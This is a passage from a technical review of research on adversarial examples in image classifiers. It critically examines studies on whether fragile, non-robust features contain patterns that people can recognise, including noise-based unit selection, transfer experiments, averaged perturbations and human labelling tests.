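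If the remaining layers only added up the channels, noise could never help in this way, because cross-entropy curves upwards as a function of such sums and random variation raises its average. But the usual designs of both networks turn negative values into zero somewhere around the last convolution. If this happens after the noise is added, it removes the downward swings and keeps the upward ones. A channel resting at zero would then have an average output of 0.40 under noise with a standard deviation of 1. Fitting could therefore strengthen a channel by making it noisier, which would lower the loss for channels that favour the correct label. The selection would then work much like the one in the four-unit example.

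In practice, the outcome depends on exactly where the noise enters and whether the fit settles within 200 rounds. All the noise levels start at a standard deviation of about 0.69, so an ignored channel could still count as robust if T were low and the fit stopped before its noise had fallen.

The shared threshold also means that rescaling one channel can change whether others count as robust. Multiplying a channel's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes that channel's natural variance 100 times larger. T may rise with it, and other channels that counted as robust may drop below the threshold although nothing about them has changed. Comparing each channel's fitted noise with its own natural variance would avoid this.

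### When the two groups change places

As Kim and colleagues raised β, the accuracy of the robust units first increased and then fell, while that of the non-robust units kept rising. Above β = 5, the non-robust units were more accurate than the robust ones in some of the networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The number of robust channels shrank throughout. Kim and colleagues explain that a strong bottleneck misses some robust units, which are then classed as non-robust.

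The formula can explain the reversal more simply. A large β makes the divergence outweigh the cross-entropy, so every channel moves towards its natural variance and ends up at or below T. The non-robust group then grows to include nearly the whole network and nearly matches its accuracy, while the robust group has too few channels left to classify anything. If this explanation is right, the reversal is not evidence of how the channels respond to an attack.

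They used these same accuracy curves to choose β for the main experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with values from 0.3 to 1.0 depending on the network and dataset. The clear separation between the groups is therefore partly a result of how they chose β. A measure of sensitivity that did not depend on the labels, such as how far an attack can move each channel, would give an independent basis for choosing β.

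### Standard networks

The 2019 experiments found non-robust features by attacking standard networks, but Kim and colleagues did their main analysis on adversarially trained ones. Their procedure did not separate the groups as expected in standard networks. The non-robust units were more accurate than the robust ones, and very few channels counted as robust. They attribute this to standard training, which lets a network rely on any predictive feature, including fragile ones, and they consider noise tolerance a poor criterion for standard networks.

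That explanation agrees with the 2019 account, in which standard networks depend heavily on non-robust features. But the same result could arise without any difference in sensitivity. A standard network is usually correct and confident on ordinary pictures, so the cross-entropy is already close to zero and changing the noise can barely lower it. The divergence then determines most noise levels, and nearly every channel is classed as non-robust. An adversarially trained network is less accurate and usually less confident, so the cross-entropy has more influence. Comparing the two kinds of network on pictures they classify with equal confidence would help distinguish the two explanations.

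Either way, the procedure failed to isolate non-robust features in the kind of network where Ilyas and colleagues had found them. The recognisable images therefore come from networks whose training discouraged reliance on such features. These images are still relevant, because small perturbations change many of these networks' answers. But any features that remain after adversarial training may be unusually easy for people to recognise.

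### The images of the non-robust units

Kim and colleagues used feature visualisation to see what each group of units responds to. They applied frequency penalties and random transformations, which can suppress fine detail. For each example, they show one image for all the units, one for the robust group and one for the non-robust group. Below each image is the label that the later layers give when they receive only those units.

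When an attack made the network mistake a deer for a frog, the robust group's label was "deer" and the non-robust group's was "frog". Other examples pair a sulphur butterfly with a cauliflower and a house number 5 with a 3. They report that the non-robust group's image resembles the class the network wrongly chose, and also the image for all the units of the attacked picture. When they blended the two groups in changing proportions, the image changed smoothly from one class to the other. They conclude that people can recognise content in both groups.

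The labels below the images come from the network, and Kim and colleagues report no test in which people named the images without seeing the labels. The paper also shows a limited set of examples and does not report how often the images were legible.

The examples suggest another explanation for the match with the attacked class. Before any attack, the non-robust units already predict "cauliflower" for the butterfly and "gazelle" for a mushroom, the same labels the whole network gives after the attack. In one failed attack, the network still classifies a bird as a bird, while its non-robust units predict "frog", as they did for the unaltered picture. The non-robust units may therefore contain the evidence for the network's second most likely class. An attack that only needs some wrong answer will often end at that class because it is the easiest to reach. The non-robust units would then match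 the attacked label even if they were no more fragile than the others.

This would also explain why the images look like objects. Maximising a group of units that push the network towards the answer "frog" should produce something froglike, particularly in an adversarially trained network. Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognisable images from single units of such networks without choosing the units for fragility. Comparing the images with ones from random groups of the same size would show whether fragility makes any difference.

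Even a perfectly legible image would not show whether an attack changes what people recognise in it, because the units could be mixtures like the truck feature described earlier.

### How much the answer depends on each group

The experiment that silenced one group of units at a time also gives evidence about whether the network uses them. When Kim and colleagues removed the non-robust units, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures rose by 20.14 percentage points, so these units must have affected the answer on at least a fifth of the pictures. This holds however the fit chose the units, but it applies only to whole groups and doesn't show what any single unit does.

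Further evidence comes from attacks designed to strengthen the loss gradient through one group of units. The gradient through a unit measures how quickly the loss changes as the unit's activation changes. Strengthening it through the non-robust units cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.7 to 27.4 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent when the attack used the robust units. For WRN-28-10, accuracy fell from 82.6 to 17.1 and 28.9 per cent respectively. Attacks through the non-robust units lowered accuracy more in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method, although for one SVHN network the resulting accuracies were almost equal, at 8.1 and 9.0 per cent.

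This consistency suggests a real but modest difference between the groups. An attack through the units that supposedly withstand perturbation still lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 43.8 percentage points, so small changes to the picture can act through them too. The groups also differ in size, and a larger group gives an attack more units to work through, so groups of equal size would make a fairer comparison.

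The fragile-unit attack also lowered accuracy more than established methods did. It left VGG-16 at 27.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for CW, which ran with matching settings. Projected gradient descent left the network at 44.7 per cent, but that comparison is less informative because the method worked under a different kind of limit.

Kim and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They approximate the output under noise as the output with noise in the robust units alone, plus a correction proportional to the noise in the non-robust units. A larger correction means a less accurate prediction. But this approximation holds for small noise in any group of units, however sensitive they are to changes in the picture. The argument relies on the fit to determine which units go into the correction term, so the fit's problems affect the argument too.

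### The same group's turn to causal features

In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) studied the last convolutional layer again with a different method. They criticised earlier explanations of adversarial examples for measuring only associations, and they listed non-robust features among the possible confounders. A confounder influences two quantities and so creates a misleading correlation between them. This is more cautious than their earlier conclusion that non-robust features are the primary cause.

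Their new method borrows instrumental variables from economics. People with more education earn more, but ability might raise both. Living near a college can serve as an instrument because it makes education more likely and, one may assume, has no other effect on earnings. Economists can therefore use the differences in education that come from it to estimate the effect of education itself. In the 2023 paper, the instrument is the change that an attack causes in a layer's activations. One small network learns to turn this change into activations that lead to the correct label, while another searches for the changes that make this hardest. The researchers call the corrected activations causal features.

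The method works only if the instrument affects the answer solely through the attacked activations. As evidence, the 2023 paper reports that the later layers reach 0.0 per cent accuracy when they receive only the change, for three networks and three datasets. The researchers take this to mean that the change contains no helpful information. But two of the datasets have ten classes, and if those classes are balanced, an input unrelated to the label would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Zero accuracy means that the change reliably points away from the correct class, so it does contain information about the label.

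The images in this paper again look like objects to the researchers. In one example, the worst-case change turns red flowers in a photograph of a fence into something like a hen's comb, and in another it turns people into langurs, a kind of monkey. The researchers did not test this with independent raters here either. Adding causal features to ordinary adversarial training raised VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack only slightly, from 40.7 to 42.7 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that using the corrected activations directly would require both the attacked picture and the original. Their earlier selection of robust units had a similar limitation, since it needed the correct label.

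### Other ways of ranking sensitivity

*Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) is one of several methods that measure vulnerability without fitting a noise level to each unit. It ranks a network's weights instead of its units, in order to remove weights without losing robustness. The ranking uses how the slope of the loss under attack changes as the weights change (second-order information). This ties it directly to adversarial examples, but a weight has no obvious picture that people could try to recognise.

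*Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* estimates how perturbations affect a network's predictions as a whole. It reports that vulnerability varies between targets, and that deeper networks and better defences do not remove this variation. A ranking of units averaged over all classes could therefore miss units that matter for only a few classes.

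*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) offers the closest alternative to the noise method. It divides a layer's activations into those that help the network answer correctly and those responsible for its mistakes under attack. Older defences switched off the second kind, but this method adjusts them to recover cues that might still help. It improved the robustness of existing adversarial training by up to 8.57 per cent, which suggests that the fragile activations contain useful information about the correct class as well as evidence for the attacker's. But the method sorts activations by whether they help or harm the prediction, so, like the noise method, it mixes how sensitive an activation is with how useful it is.

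All these divisions become harder to interpret when one unit supports several classes. Wei, Guo and Wang argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that features shared by several classes help adversarially trained networks to classify robustly. A unit that responds to four legs, for example, would support both "deer" and "horse". If an attack makes the network label a deer as a horse, that unit supports both the correct and the incorrect label, and its activation may be unchanged.

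## Whether non-robust features share patterns with robust ones

Kim and colleagues looked for recognisable content in fragile units by computing images that excite them. Springer and colleagues had already tried a less direct approach that needs no such images. They asked whether a standard network's non-robust features respond to parts of the same objects as robust features do. If so, a perturbation that looks like static can still alter a feature of a dog or a cat.

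### Three types of pattern

Springer and colleagues sort the patterns a network might learn into three types:

- Type A patterns are large and recognisable, such as the shape of a whole dog. Robust features respond to these.
- Type B patterns are small parts of recognisable objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They predict the class well, but they look meaningless alone, and a small perturbation can change them.
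- Type C patterns are artefacts of the dataset that predict the label but are unrelated to the object. The invented camera grain on the cat pictures would be one.

Non-robust features may respond to Type B patterns, Type C patterns or a mixture. The 2019 retraining experiments don't show which, because whiskers and grain would both help a network classify ordinary pictures from the same collection. The features' appearance doesn't show which either. Mouton and colleagues describe non-robust features as looking like noise once isolated in the image, but a few whiskers shown without the rest of the cat might look like noise too.

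### Testing fragile features on pictures rebuilt from robust ones

The test needs a classifier that has learned only non-robust features, and test pictures in which only robust features match the labels. If non-robust features respond only to Type C patterns, the classifier should score at chance on these pictures. A higher score suggests that it has learned Type B patterns.

Springer and colleagues trained the classifier on a random-target set of perturbed and relabelled pictures. For CIFAR-10, they made ten copies of every picture, one perturbed towards each class, with an L2 limit of 0.5. They made the test pictures by the rebuilding method of Ilyas and colleagues, which uses gradient descent to change a random test picture until a robust network's activations for it are close to those for another picture, such as one of a frog. They repeated this with networks trained against L2 perturbations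 of sizes (ε) from 1/256 to 1.

Starting from a random picture separates patterns that merely occur together. In ordinary photographs, camera grain accompanies every cat. If the robust network doesn't respond to grain, nothing in the descent favors adding it, so a classifier that relies on grain will fail on the rebuilt cats. But if the robust network's response to a cat's face depends partly on whiskers, the descent will tend to add them, and a classifier that relies on whiskers can still succeed.

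Robust features can leak into a random-target set, so Springer and colleagues trained a second classifier on a fixed-target set as a control. Any robust features it learns should lower its score by leading it to label a rebuilt frog "horse", the next class in the list.

They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-9, a version of Restricted ImageNet with pictures 64 pixels square:

| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary pictures | Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
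|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, control | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, control | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Guessing evenly among the classes would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 11.1 per cent on ImageNet-9.

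### How far the control supports shared patterns

On CIFAR-10, the first classifier scores about twice the chance rate, but leakage could explain much of that. The control beats chance by only 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points. Springer and colleagues argue that this margin understates the effect, because the control should score below chance without Type B patterns. For example, if it called a rebuilt frog a "horse" a fifth of the time and otherwise guessed evenly, it would score 8 per cent, and a real score of 13 per cent would leave five points to explain. But if the control had learned nothing from the visible content, it would score 10 per cent without Type B patterns. Scoring its answers against the shifted labels would show which case is closer to the truth.

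The control was also a weak classifier, with 21.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 43.7 per cent for the fixed-target network of Ilyas and colleagues. A better-trained control might have classified more of the rebuilt pictures correctly.

The control's scores at ε = 1/2 and ε = 1, 14.3 and 13.2 per cent, are the best CIFAR-10 evidence for shared patterns. The perturbations in the training sets could be as large as 0.5, and only the pictures rebuilt at these two values come from networks trained to withstand perturbations that large. A feature that withstands only 1/16 may be non-robust by the standard used to train the classifiers. Springer and colleagues write that the control loses its advantage when ε is large, but in their results it comes closest to chance at ε = 1/8, where it scores 11.0 per cent.

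More seriously, the rebuilt pictures may not be purely robust. Adversarial training leaves some fragile features in a network, and matching the network's activations can copy these into the test pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found such features in the supposedly robust training pictures from 2019. These features would raise the control's score even if no pattern were shared, so the control can't rule them out. Each set of test pictures also depends on a single robust network, whose peculiarities may affect the result. Rebuilding the pictures from several robust networks of different designs would show how much the choice of network matters.

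The ImageNet-9 scores look stronger, but their chance level is uncertain because dogs make up 118 of the 203 underlying categories. If the test pictures follow the same proportions, a classifier could score about 24 per cent without using the picture, by answering "dog" 35 per cent of the time and spreading its other answers evenly.

Another of the paper's results shows how large this effect can be. Pictures rebuilt from a standard network still look like the random pictures they started from, so a robust network should classify them by the starting object. That label will be correct only when the starting picture happens to share a class with the picture being rebuilt. On CIFAR-10 this happens a tenth of the time, and a robust network scored 9.93 per cent. On ImageNet-9, with the proportions above, it would happen about 37 per cent of the time, and the robust network scored 41.9 per cent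 in one of the paper's tables and 44.1 per cent in another.

The control's training did not encourage it to answer "dog", because every dog picture carried the next class's label, so its score may reflect shared patterns. Averaging the accuracies of the nine classes would remove most of the doubt.

Even a clear positive result would not show directly that people can recognise the patterns, because nobody in this study looked at them and named them. Springer and colleagues reason that robust features are known to be easier to interpret, so fragile features that respond to the same objects may be more interpretable than they appear. But a fragile feature could respond to a part of a recognisable object that is not itself recognisable, such as a fine texture on a dog's nose that people never notice.

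### Perturbations made with robust networks

Springer and colleagues predicted from their account that a perturbation designed to change a robust network's features should transfer better to other networks than one made with a standard network. Many small patterns can indicate "dog", so one standard network may rely on the texture of the nose and another on the edge of the ear. A robust network has to use larger patterns, which contain many of these smaller ones, so a perturbation that changes its features should also affect what many other networks use.

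They first tested a standard CIFAR-10 network on the rebuilt pictures. It scored 58.3 per cent on pictures rebuilt from another standard network's activations and 83.7 per cent on those rebuilt from the activations of a network with ε = 1/32. They conclude that robust features are more widely shared, but part of the gap may have a simpler cause. A picture rebuilt from a standard network may show an obvious ship with faint traces of a frog, and a second network may classify it as a ship even if it can detect the traces.

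The transfer test avoids this problem. It attacks networks trained at different values of ε, limiting each perturbation to an L2 size of 2.0, and tries the resulting pictures on standard networks of other designs. Slight robustness in the attacked network, around ε = 1/16, made the attacks transfer a little better when any wrong answer counted and much better when the other networks had to give a chosen wrong answer.

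The same three researchers extended the test to ImageNet, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, report. They attacked versions of ResNet-50 towards chosen classes, with an L∞ limit of 16 levels out of 255, and counted how often other networks gave the chosen answer:

| Network receiving the pictures | Made with a standard network | Made with ε = 0.1 | Made with ε = 1 |
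|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP learned by matching pictures to written descriptions, not by predicting ImageNet labels. The results in its row help qualify the finding by Li and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways. Perturbations made with a standard network almost never made CLIP predict the chosen class, but those made with a slightly robust network often did.

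A transferred class might depend on only a few vulnerable features, so Springer and colleagues also compared whole sets of activations. They perturbed 990 photographs to match the representation-layer activations of each of ten target photographs in a source network. They then measured the match in other networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional. For VGG16, the average was 0.333 with a standard source network, 0.528 at ε = 0.1 and 0.333 again at ε = 5. Similarity in the other networks also peaked at an intermediate ε. The change in similarity matters more than its absolute value, because even unrelated pictures have some similarity when activations are never negative.

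They suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that standard networks use. If so, the patterns that robust and standard networks share are weaker evidence that people can recognise what standard networks use. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues obtained their legible images from networks trained at an L2 limit of 3, where the similarity for VGG16 was down to 0.383. The networks with the clearest images are therefore not the ones that share most with standard networks, and the images may show little of what is shared.

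### Other explanations for the better transfer

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain the peak in transfer without appealing to shared objects. They measure a network's smoothness (how little its loss gradient changes as the picture changes) and its gradient similarity (how closely its gradient's direction matches that of another network's). In their experiments, stronger adversarial training made a network smoother but its gradients less like those of standard networks. On their account, the added smoothness outweighs the lost similarity only when the training is slight. They also improved transfer without adversarial training, by combining a penalty on large input gradients with a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights shift slightly.

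Better transfer is therefore weak evidence for Type B patterns. Shared features also don't easily explain why gradient similarity falls. But a gradient describes only the first small step away from a picture, while a transferable attack usually goes much further, so transfer can improve even as gradient similarity falls.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, studied why attacks transfer better from networks whose training stops early. To test an earlier hypothesis that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later, they trained networks on the robust and non-robust pictures from 2019. With both sets, attacks transferred best from a partly trained network. They attribute the effect to flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Training for flatness beat early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points. They add that adversarial training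 also produces flatter networks, so flatness may contribute to the results of Springer and colleagues too. The similar results for robust and non-robust features could come from shared patterns or from flatness affecting both.

A larger test confirms the transfer effect, though it is smaller for standard targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs and compared how well attacks transferred among some of them, counting any wrong answer as a successful attack. Standard networks were 32.88 per cent accurate under attacks made with other standard networks and 26.58 per cent accurate under attacks made with robust ones. Robust networks were 48.09 per cent accurate under attacks made with standard networks and 13.16 per cent accurate under attacks made with other robust ones. The 13.16 per cent figure suggests that robust networks have much in common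 with each other, but Type B patterns would have to link robust networks to standard ones.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares networks by their invariances, which are changes to a picture that leave a network's activations nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, robust networks of different designs shared many invariances, but standard and robust networks shared fewer.

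Jones, Springer and colleagues claimed in 2022 that robust networks trained for the same task become highly similar. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich retested this with ordinary and rebuilt pictures in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025). Networks gave the same answers more often on rebuilt pictures as their robustness increased, but they agreed less often on ordinary pictures. The rebuilt pictures from standard networks again looked almost exactly like their starting pictures, which may have held down agreement at low robustness. Klabunde and colleagues attribute the disagreement on ordinary pictures to the final classifier, because training a new one on the same activations increased agreement. Robust networks may therefore detect similar patterns but weigh them differently.

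None of these later studies repeats the test with rebuilt pictures and a fixed-target control. Artificial data would allow a cleaner version, because the researcher decides which small patterns belong to which large ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* comes close to this, but it keeps its strong and weak directions in separate sets, and so assumes the separation that Springer and colleagues question. If some of the weak directions were made parts of the strong ones, researchers could check whether the test detects shared patterns that are known to exist.

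## What people see in adversarial perturbations

Springer and colleagues used classifiers' scores to infer what fragile features respond to. A more direct method is to show people the perturbations, or pictures that contain them, and record their answers. In some experiments, people name what a pattern shows. In others, they guess which label a network gave a picture, or choose between two pictures so that researchers can measure whether a perturbation influences the choice.

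Only naming what a pattern depicts shows that it has recognisable content. Someone can guess a network's label from a patch of orange without seeing the object in the pattern, and can lean towards "cat" without knowing what in the picture looks catlike. A correct guess or a small bias still shows that human vision picks up something from the pattern. That would contradict a claim that such patterns have no effect on people, but not the claim that people can't tell what they are.

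### Averaging perturbations from 270 networks

Menn and colleagues suspected that perturbations look like static for two reasons: each network's gradient is noisy, and each network has learned only some of an object's features, so its perturbation alters only parts of the object. If the noise differs between networks, averaging their perturbations should cancel it and combine the parts into something more complete.

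They took ten photographs from each of 20 ImageNet classes, including great white shark, tree frog, ambulance and pizza. They made ten copies of each photograph, added slightly different random noise to each copy, and attacked 270 networks on every copy. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph into one. The main attack was the basic iterative method, which is closely related to projected gradient descent, with an L∞ limit of 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 5 levels out of 255. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

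To display an average, Menn and colleagues reversed its sign, so that dark areas became light, and matched its brightness and contrast to those of typical ImageNet pictures. Twelve people labelled each set of 50 averages. After the researchers dropped the most and least accurate person in each set, the mean accuracy was 80.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The trimming can't explain this result, because the mean for all twelve would be at least 74 per cent even if the least accurate person in every set had got everything wrong.

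This is the clearest evidence that people can recognise something in adversarial perturbations. Choosing from a list was easier than naming the object without one, because a rough outline of a shark is enough to rule out an ambulance and a pizza. But no one could score 80 per cent without seeing much of the object.

People saw only the averages from this one attack. For the other conditions, Menn and colleagues used a VGG-16 network, which was not one of the 270, as the judge:

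| Attack | Perturbations from one network | Averaged perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| CW | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

VGG-16 is a poor substitute for a person because it was trained on photographs, not perturbations, and scored 56 per cent where people scored 80.7 per cent. People might therefore recognise some of the single-network perturbations that VGG-16 misclassified. Testing people on these perturbations is the most important missing comparison, because Ilyas and colleagues built each relabelled training set with perturbations from one network.

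Averaging is not always necessary. On handwritten digits, a network correctly classified 46 per cent of single-network perturbations from the CW attack and 44 per cent of the averages. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 9 or 10 per cent for single-network perturbations and between 21 and 63 per cent for the averages. Chance is 10 per cent on both datasets.

### What averaging keeps and what it removes

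A pattern that appears in an average of perturbations must be present in at least one of them, but it may be only a tiny part of each. Suppose every perturbation is the sum of a pattern shared by all networks and a part specific to one network, and the specific part is ten times stronger. The shared pattern then accounts for about 1 per cent of the perturbation's sum of squared changes, and a viewer would see only static.

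If the parts of the perturbations peculiar to each of the 270 networks are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √270, or about 16, and leaves the shared pattern unchanged. The shared pattern would then be 1.6 times as strong as everything else, and a viewer could easily see it. Averaging over each network's ten noisy copies doesn't shrink the peculiar parts, because they affect all ten copies.

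Averaging therefore reveals faint content but also discards whatever the networks do not share. The discarded part probably includes quirks like those Nakkiran isolated, which carry no useful information. It may also include useful features that only some networks have learned, and people might find these as meaningless as claimed in the 2019 paper. Averaging can also assemble an object that no single perturbation contains. For example, if some networks contribute a shark's fin and others its tail, someone who recognises the shark in the average might not recognise the fin alone.

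Menn and colleagues argue that averaging does not change the nature of the perturbations, because the averages still fool networks. Perturbations made with ResNet-50 alone cut that network's accuracy to zero but left three other networks with a mean accuracy of 63.3 per cent. The averaged perturbations cut the mean accuracy of those three to 13.2 per cent, although none of the three had contributed to the averages. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

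The shared pattern can clearly fool networks, but the test does not show how much it contributes to an ordinary attack. Before the test, Menn and colleagues set every pixel's change to the full 0.02 and kept only its direction, so a pattern that had been faint in each original perturbation was tested at full strength. A better test would subtract the shared pattern from one network's perturbation and check whether the remainder still fooled that network.

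Their comparison of different attacks does support the idea of a shared pattern. They measured how similar two attacks' perturbations of the same photograph were within the object's outline, using cosine similarity, which is about 0 for unrelated perturbations. With one network, the mean similarity across all photographs ranged from 0.13 to 0.31, depending on the pair of attacks. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 when they compared the averaged perturbations instead. Attacks that search by trial and error, without using gradients, also produced visible objects after averaging, although Menn and colleagues could test these on only 10 to 40 photographs.

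### Negatives of the object and parts of another class

The averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks look like faint negatives of the object in the photograph. Adding such a negative to the photograph lowers the object's contrast, which weakens the evidence for the correct class. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Attack programs usually clip pixel values that go beyond black or white, which can copy the photograph's light and dark areas into the perturbation. Menn and colleagues left the values unclipped to avoid creating the effect by accident.

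The averages from targeted attacks add parts of the chosen class to the photograph, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. When they pushed a Siamese cat towards "tiger", its fur and blue eyes turned orange and its stripes grew stronger. A hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. These are selected examples, and the naming test did not include targeted perturbations.

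The generation effect also depends on the two classes being alike. When they are unlike, as with a car and a snake, there are many ways to make one more like the other, and Menn and colleagues report that changes from different networks tend to cancel out when averaged. This weakens their proposal that recognisable features partly explain the 2019 retraining results, because those experiments used targeted attacks on a single network, often between classes as different as frog and truck. The 80.7 per cent figure comes from untargeted attacks on 270 networks, and people named the object already in the photograph.

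A visible negative can come from a robust feature. The pointed ear in the earlier example is 100 levels darker than its background. An attacker with a limit of 5 levels can lighten the ear, reducing the difference to 95. Anyone who saw the enlarged perturbation would recognise an ear, but the ear feature has hardly changed and is still strong evidence for "cat". Small changes like this to robust features also cause the leakage described earlier.

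Recognisable content in a perturbation is therefore evidence about the direction of the attack. Researchers could test whether it is connected with non-robust features by repeating the fixed-target experiment with averaged perturbations. If a new network learned to classify ordinary pictures from them, people could then try to name the same patterns.

### Perturbing only the object or only the background

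Menn and colleagues also tested whether the recognisable content is what fools networks. They used existing outlines of the objects to divide each averaged perturbation in two, then applied only the part inside the outline or only the part outside it. They shifted every changed pixel by 0.02. The four test networks classified 81.8 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly. Perturbing only the object cut this to between 32.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the attack, and perturbing only the background cut it to between 60.6 and 69.0 per cent.

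The object covered less area than the background (a ratio of 0.83), so the number of pixels changed does not explain the difference. The difference also persisted when Menn and colleagues allowed larger changes, raising the limit to 0.1 in a version without the noisy copies. Accuracy fell as low as 11.3 per cent when they perturbed the object, but levelled off between 61.4 and 66.9 per cent when they perturbed the background.

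The experiment shows that changes to the object matter more than changes around it. It doesn't show that recognisable changes matter most, because Menn and colleagues counted everything inside the outline as recognisable. A shark's outline may contain both a visible fin and a faint texture that nobody could name, and changing either could fool a network that takes most of its evidence from the shark.

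Repeating the test with perturbations from a single network would help separate the effect of location from that of recognisability, because VGG-16 could not identify the objects in those perturbations. If they also did far more damage inside the outline than outside it, location would be enough to explain the result. A stricter test would split the pattern inside the outline into a coarse shape that people can name and a remainder that they can't, and apply the two at equal strength.

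### Guessing the label a network gave

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. About 1,800 people took part in eight online experiments. Five used "fooling images", which other researchers had built from scratch so that a network would label them as objects with high confidence. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a visible patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces. None of the experiments used faint changes spread over a whole photograph.

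Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people beat chance, such as 88 per cent of those choosing from 48 labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that someone could count as beating chance by matching the network on only two of the 48 images. They calculate that about 45 per cent of blindfolded people would pass this test. They therefore worked out the average agreement in each experiment, shown in the table below.

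The last column applies a standard correction for guessing, (agreement − chance) / (100 − chance). It gives the percentage of answers a person would have to know if they guessed at random on the rest. This is a simplification, but it lets us compare tasks with different numbers of options.

| Pictures and options | Agreement | Chance | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48.4% |
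| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23.2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guessing the network's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| Fooling images like coloured static, eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Photographs with a corner patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% | 47.0% |
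| Objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 59.6% | 50% | 19.1% |

On the same scale, the result of Menn and colleagues is about 80 per cent.

The question "What is this?" comes closest to naming, and it produced one of the lowest scores. Even that score depended on a minority of the images. Dujmović and colleagues found that one fooling image looked like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 was at or below chance. The corner patches scored higher, but some were plainly visible and looked like miniature versions of the target object. These patches show that an attack can contain recognisable content when it doesn't have to be faint.

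Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments with about 200 people in each. In one, they showed people ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each: the network's label and three alternatives, which were either random or chosen to share obvious traits with the image. For a bright orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time with random alternatives and 28.5 per cent with competing ones, where guessing would give 25 per cent. After correction for guessing, these figures are 33.1 and 4.7 per cent. People had mostly been using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely answers. The network was more than 99 per cent confident in its labels, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

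Another of their experiments used images closer to adversarial perturbations. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18, two standard networks, assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 99 per cent confidence. Participants saw three of these images beside five photographs of a class and picked the image that matched the photographs. Participants did no better than chance, and no image had a success rate significantly above chance.

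This supports the 2019 description for patterns made with a single network. But people saw the pattern together with the random pixels it started from, and those pixels could have hidden a faint object. Dujmović and colleagues could test for this by subtracting the starting pixels and enlarging what remained, as Menn and colleagues did with perturbations.

They also tested fooling images that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. With competing labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. So people can't always name a pattern that many networks share, and agreement among networks alone can't explain Menn and colleagues' success. Their averages were based on photographs of real objects, whereas the fooling images had no object to begin with.

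Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people had truly recognised most of the images. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon after a tiny perturbation. They attributed this to the limits of eyesight and thought it was weak evidence about how people classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the same algorithm can produce both legible and illegible fooling images, so eyesight can't be the main explanation. For faint perturbations, enlarging the pattern would show how much of people's difficulty is due to eyesight.

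### Perturbations in briefly shown photographs

People can usually identify a perturbed photograph correctly, so a small effect on their judgement is hard to detect. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder by showing each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns. The 38 participants chose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage).

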